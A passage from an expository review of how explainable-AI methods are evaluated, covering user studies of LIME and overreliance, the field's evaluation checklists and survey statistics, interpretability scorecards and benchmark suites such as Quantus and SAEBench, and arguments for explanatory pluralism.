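The experiment is less clear about whether global explanations are better than local ones. The most successful group had both highlights and a list, so it received more information than any other group. No group saw a list made by combining LIME's scores over many reviews, which could have worked just as well. These editing skills could help an honest reviewer avoid a false accusation, but they could also help a writer of fake reviews escape detection.

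Arora and colleagues also tested a linear model whose exact word weights participants could see during training. Seeing the weights didn't improve participants' guesses either. It helped them lower the model's confidence by an extra 13.8 points while the weights were visible, but by only 2.9 points on test reviews (interval −0.2 to 6.0). An explanation can therefore be completely accurate and help people while they see it, without teaching them much they can use later.

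The failure to improve guessing fits several other studies. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output on new examples. People in the apartment-price experiment could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues also found no improvement in guessing.

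Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six approaches to explanation against giving no explanation, in a study of 286 people working with an AI agent. It reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. A bank therefore can't assume that an explanation will have the same effect on its own customers as it had in one experiment, whether it helped or failed there.

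### Overreliance

*Overreliance* is following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. An explanation that people like can increase it by making the model seem competent and checking seem unnecessary. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's recommendations to approve or refuse loans, and 80 of them are right. The table shows how an explanation she finds convincing might change her decisions.

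| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations she follows (of 20) | 10 | 19 |
| Recommendations she follows in total | 80 | 97 |
| Good decisions | 80 | 79 |

With the explanation, she agrees with the model much more often and may feel surer of herself, but she makes slightly worse decisions because she accepts eight more good recommendations and nine more bad ones.

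This explanation would score well on one of the four attributes in the study of car explanations, enticement to act on a prediction. A high score is a good sign only if people feel less enticed when the prediction is wrong. The snow that LIME highlighted in the husky photograph made people less enticed, because it gave them a reason to distrust the classifier. That explanation was accurate and useful, but it would have scored low on enticement.

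The explanations people follow most closely can also be the ones that help them least. Arora and colleagues recorded which words participants edited first. With LIME, 67% of first edits were to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients and 47% for the surrogate's weights. About 20% would be expected if the highlights had made no difference. Yet the LIME group had the worst average results on the test reviews. Participants were trying to change the model's output, so this isn't overreliance on its advice.

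Zukerman cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To trust or to think*, which proposes "cognitive forcing functions" to reduce overreliance by making a person think about a case before accepting the advice. For example, the bank could hide the model's recommendation until the loan officer has recorded her own. She might find this tedious and give the system a lower rating, so a bank that chose between designs by their ratings could easily reject the one that prevented more mistakes.

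A bank needs to know how people rate explanations, because people may ignore an explanation they find confusing or irritating. Ratings are also easy to collect, and they can show that a text is too long or doesn't answer the reader's question. But they are poor evidence of accuracy. In Pal and colleagues' study of written reasoning, ratings were more closely related to agreement between models than to correct answers.

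Before adopting an explanation, the bank could test loan officers on recommendations it knows to be right and on others it knows to be wrong, and report the results separately. In the example above, the total number of good decisions hardly changes, from 80 to 79. The separate results show that the officer now catches only one of the model's 20 mistakes, down from ten.

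## Which criteria XAI research has measured

Researchers who propose an explanation method rarely test it on the people who will use it, such as a bank's loan officers. More often they compute a score. The field's own checklists give some idea of which virtues those scores measure and which they miss.

### The field's checklists beside the virtues

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, summarised in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). In an *application-grounded* evaluation, domain experts use the explanations in a real task. In a *human-grounded* one, lay people do a simplified version of the task. A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a computed measure, such as an explanation's length, as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think stand-ins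 work best once studies with people have confirmed that the kind of explanation is understandable.

Three other checklists use properties instead of levels. Nauta and colleagues list twelve, called Co-12 because every name begins with "co". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, compare earlier lists and settle on seven. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles in 2021, one of which is that a system should supply explanations. The last column of the table applies Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels to each virtue.

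| Virtue | Co-12 | VXAI | NIST | Level of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs as the model | Output-completeness | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy | Functional |
| Same reasons as the model | Correctness | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy | Functional |
| Simplicity | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony | Part of "meaningful" | Functional for length, human for ease |
| Coverage | Part of output-completeness | Coverage | None | Functional |
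| Stating what is not explained | None | None | Knowledge limits, in part | Functional |
| Unification | None | None | None | Functional |
| Depth | Contrastivity, in part | Part of plausibility | None | Functional |
| Freedom from contradiction | None | None | None | Functional |
| Similar explanations for similar cases | Continuity | Continuity | None | Functional |
| Fit with readers' beliefs | Coherence | Plausibility | Part of "meaningful" | Human |
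| Usefulness for the reader's purpose | Context | Part of plausibility | Part of "meaningful" | Application |

The criteria match less closely than their names suggest. VXAI defines "fidelity" as reflecting the model's true reasoning, but Dembinsky and colleagues also count a surrogate's agreement with the model's outputs as a measure of it. Nauta and colleagues treat correctness and output-completeness as separate criteria and warn that agreement on outputs doesn't show correctness. They cite a 2020 proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, it is possible to build another with the same outputs but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. A surrogate that used race in Rudin's example could do well on output-completeness and badly on correctness, and both results would count towards fidelity under VXAI.

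In Co-12 and VXAI, "consistency" means that the same input always gets the same explanation. LIME can fail this criterion because it alters inputs at random. An explanation that contradicts itself can still meet it if the explanation is the same every time.

Nauta and colleagues add that if two models give the same output for every possible input, a method that uses only inputs and outputs should explain them identically. Dembinsky and colleagues reject requiring the same explanation for different models, because models can reach the same predictions by different reasoning. Their objection holds for methods that inspect a model's internals. But a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish two models whose outputs always match, so any difference between its explanations would come from the method.

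XAI research measures depth least well. Nauta and colleagues describe contrastivity as answering "why not?" and "what if?" questions, but the three tests they list under it check for something easier, such as whether the heatmap for "wolf" differs from the heatmap for "husky". Two heatmaps can differ without showing what change to the photograph would change the label. A better test of depth, which they describe under continuity, is whether an explanation correctly predicts the output for a slightly altered input.

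VXAI's "coverage" requires only that every input have some explanation. SHAP fully meets it because it can produce scores for any applicant, even though applicant A's scores give other applicants no information. None of the checklists includes unification.

NIST's principle of *knowledge limits* requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. This resembles consilience, which Zukerman defines as including a statement of what the explanation can't explain, but NIST's principle concerns the limits of the model rather than those of the explanation. The loan model could be well within its limits when it decides on B, even though a rule built from applicants with low debts would be outside its own. Müller and colleagues' "not covered" label, which marks cases that their theory of a model can't explain, comes closer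 to what consilience requires.

### How often researchers test each property

Nauta and colleagues' survey is the best record of practice from 2014 to 2020. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret". Of the 606 papers they found, 312 introduced an explanation method.

- 33% of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable.
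- 58% measured some property quantitatively.
- 22% ran a user study, and about a quarter of those studies involved domain experts. That makes roughly one paper in twenty.

Earlier surveys found less testing. In one from 2018, 5% of papers evaluated their method. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice of conferences may explain part of the difference. In their sample, quantitative testing became slightly more common over the years, while user studies stayed at around 20%.

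Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative tests, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. Across the whole sample, researchers most often measured coherence and output-completeness, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity. Coherence tests check whether an explanation matches what people expect, and output-completeness tests check whether it matches what the model returned, but an explanation can pass both and still give the wrong reasons for the model's output.

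In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure for studies with people. They found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 253 also contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. Only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a human study.

The 22% and 0.7% figures have different denominators, so they don't show that the share fell. Nauta and colleagues divided by papers that introduced a method at a selective conference, whereas Suh and colleagues divided by everything their keywords returned. Suh and colleagues' count would also miss a user study described in terms they didn't search for. Both figures support the conclusion that most claims about what people can understand have not been tested with people.

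Dembinsky and colleagues provide newer data, but they count the groups of metrics that measure each property. They searched three databases for reviews, most recently in January 2025, and followed the references back to the papers that first proposed each metric. They kept 362 papers and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The table counts a group under every property it measures, even if only partly.

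| VXAI property | Groups of metrics | Most often proposed kind | Papers proposing a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 21 | Comparison with a reference answer | 119 |
| Plausibility | 12 | Comparison with a reference answer | 119 |
| Continuity | 6 | Similarity for neighbouring inputs | 19 |
| Parsimony | 5 | Size of the explanation | 51 |
| Consistency | 3 | Consistency across set-ups | 11 |
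| Coverage | 2 | Share of inputs covered | 8 |
| Efficiency | 1 | Running time | 34 |

These figures show how often researchers invented or modified a metric, not how often they used one, so a paper that ran a standard deletion test unchanged wouldn't count. A large number can also be a sign of trouble, because researchers keep proposing new measures of fidelity partly because there isn't one that everyone accepts. Running time is easy to measure, so it needs only one group.

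The largest entry combines two tests worth separating. Explanations are compared either with the known right answer, in data built to have one, or with the parts of an image or text that people marked as what they would have used themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparisons with human markings tend to measure plausibility instead of fidelity.

#### Local and global explanations

Most of the methods in Nauta and colleagues' sample explain single predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues don't divide metrics into local and global, since researchers can adapt most of them, for example by averaging a local score over many inputs. But an average of local scores doesn't test a global claim. If a hundred applicants each received an accurate explanation, the average score would be perfect, but a reader could still infer the wrong general rule from those explanations.

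Dembinsky and colleagues' counts by form of explanation are a rough substitute. 25 groups of metrics apply to feature attributions, which are mostly local. For surrogates, which are often global, 11 groups have reported uses, and Dembinsky and colleagues think another 10 could be adapted. Only 2 have reported uses for written explanations. That is a serious gap now that so many people read explanations written by language models, though their search ended in January 2025 and will have missed more recent work.

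### A scorecard for explanations of network internals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four approaches from mechanistic interpretability against their own list of virtues. The approaches are sparse autoencoders, circuits, compact proofs and clustering, which sorts inputs or internal activity into groups and explains each case by what the model does with a typical member of its group. Each grade shows whether an approach takes a virtue into account well, moderately or poorly. Here are three of the virtues.

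| | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step causes | Poorly | Moderately | Well | Well |
| Falsifiability | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| General laws | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Moderately |

They conclude that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. A general law might state which circuits any network will develop when trained on a certain kind of task. They suggest that cataloguing a network's features without such laws is like naming beetle species without learning how they evolved or interact.

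The two authors assign the marks by judgement, using a rubric that they publish so that others can repeat the exercise. For example, they give circuits a moderate mark for simplicity. Under the rubric, only approaches that measure description length or Kolmogorov complexity get the top mark, while those that use weaker measures, such as counting parts, get a moderate one. The moderate mark for circuits seems fair because researchers judge them partly by minimality, which requires every part to matter.

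Yet minimality is a weaker criterion than counting parts. A circuit with 26 attention heads and a rival with 40 can both be minimal if neither has an idle head, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. The mark is generous in that respect. It also depends on a disputed ranking of simplicity measures, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call the right measure for interpretability an open question.

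The scorecard also puts ordinary sparse autoencoders and the version that minimises description length in one column, so they share a mark for simplicity even though the rubric calls for different marks. The ordinary kind should get a moderate mark, because its users count active items, and the other kind should get the top mark.

The marks reflect what researchers look for when they use an approach, so an approach can do well on accuracy because its users measure accuracy carefully, even if the explanations turn out to be wrong. Unlike the other three approaches, compact proofs are a way to evaluate explanations that researchers have produced by other means, so their good marks don't make them an alternative to circuits.

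### What benchmark suites compute

A benchmark suite applies a fixed set of metrics to several explanation methods, using the same models and inputs, so researchers can rank the methods. Quantus, a toolkit that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, has six groups of metrics for feature attributions, with 27 metrics in total.

- *Faithfulness* metrics alter the features that an explanation scores highly and record the change in the model's output.
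- *Robustness* metrics alter the input slightly and compare the explanations.
- *Localisation* metrics check whether the high scores fall where a person would expect.
- *Complexity* metrics favour explanations that concentrate on few features.
- *Randomisation* metrics scramble the model and check that the explanation changes.
- *Axiomatic* metrics check mathematical properties, such as whether the scores add up to the right total.

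Together, these groups cover accuracy, stability, plausibility and simplicity, but none is devoted to depth or unification. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) defines its terms more thoroughly, arranging properties in a hierarchy and giving each a formal definition, and applies the framework to LIME and SHAP.

Ranking methods by a metric can be circular if a method was designed to do well on it. LIME fits its scores to match the model near the input, so high local fidelity shows mainly that the optimisation worked. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactual methods, which often search for counterfactuals close to the original input.

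#### Whether the rankings agree

Metrics often rank explanation methods differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein et al., 2024) compared 17 attribution methods for computer vision using 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make the rankings unreliable.

Some disagreement between metrics is harmless, because a method can be stable without being accurate. Disagreement is more worrying when two metrics are meant to measure the same virtue. Deletion tests, for example, depend on the value that replaces a deleted feature. If one method ranks A's income first and another ranks her debt first, the first method scores higher in a suite that replaces values with zero, and the second scores higher in a suite that uses B's values.

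Combining the metrics doesn't solve the problem, because the winner can depend on the formula. Suppose a method that gives everyone identical scores gets 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for faithfulness, while a rival gets 0.6 and 0.4. The useless method wins on the ordinary average, 0.55 to 0.50, but loses on the harmonic mean, 0.18 to 0.48, because the harmonic mean penalises a low value on either metric. Dembinsky and colleagues report proposals for both kinds of average and no consensus on which to use.

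Benchmark suites for internal explanations put more emphasis on practical tasks. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) scores sparse autoencoders on eight metrics, including how well their learned features separate concepts and whether they help researchers remove knowledge from a model. Tests of more than 200 autoencoders showed that gains on the usual proxy metrics, such as reconstruction at a given number of active features, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse than others on the proxy metrics but separated concepts much better.

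Other benchmarks compare autoencoders with simpler tools. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tests methods for detecting a concept inside a language model and for steering the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the model's average activity without the concept from its average activity with it. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether methods can find the part of a network that carries a given variable. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons on this test.

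These results agree with one another more than the attribution rankings do, perhaps because a practical task leaves less room for choosing a favourable definition. But steering a model is different from explaining it, since a prompt can make a chatbot mention bridges without revealing how the network represents them.

Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those of naive or random baselines. Such comparisons matter because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones.

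### One standard or several

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues against a single standard for explanations because people use "explanation" for at least four things. Each identifies a different point where someone could intervene, so each calls for different criteria.

| Yao's term | Purpose | An example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Expose the model's inner mechanism | Which neurons an engineer should repair |
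| Explication | Make an output understandable | Why the model approved A |
| Expectation | Support stable generalisations | The full loan rule |
| Role | Justify using the model in its social setting | Why the bank uses a model, and who can overrule it |

An explanation for an engineer succeeds if the repair works, while one for A has to help her understand her approval. Yao also argues that no one kind of explanation can replace the others. A complete account of the electrons in a computer's processor would not help most people understand what a program does, and one of the model's neurons might not help A.

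A shared standard would let researchers compare results across teams. Ayonrinde and Jaburi blame slow progress in mechanistic interpretability on the lack of a universal approach to evaluation, and they define each virtue mathematically so that different teams will measure the same thing. Without a shared standard, developers can also choose criteria that their own method meets, as Schuster and Boge's account of the ground-truth problem suggests they already do. A vendor whose heatmaps failed every test of faithfulness could say they were meant only to be understandable.

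Pluralists can reply that the reader's purpose determines the criteria, and that evaluators should write them down before scoring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by letting researchers with different goals weight the virtues differently. Yao distinguishes whether an explanation is true from whether it produces understanding, and accepts that we can demand both. The vendor's excuse then fails, because a heatmap that misrepresents the model can't help anyone understand it, however clear the heatmap looks.

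Even if every explanation had to be accurate, the same metric couldn't check them all. If the bank tells A that a loan officer reviews every refusal, that explanation of the model's role has to be true, but someone would have to check it against the bank's records because deletion tests and fidelity scores can't.
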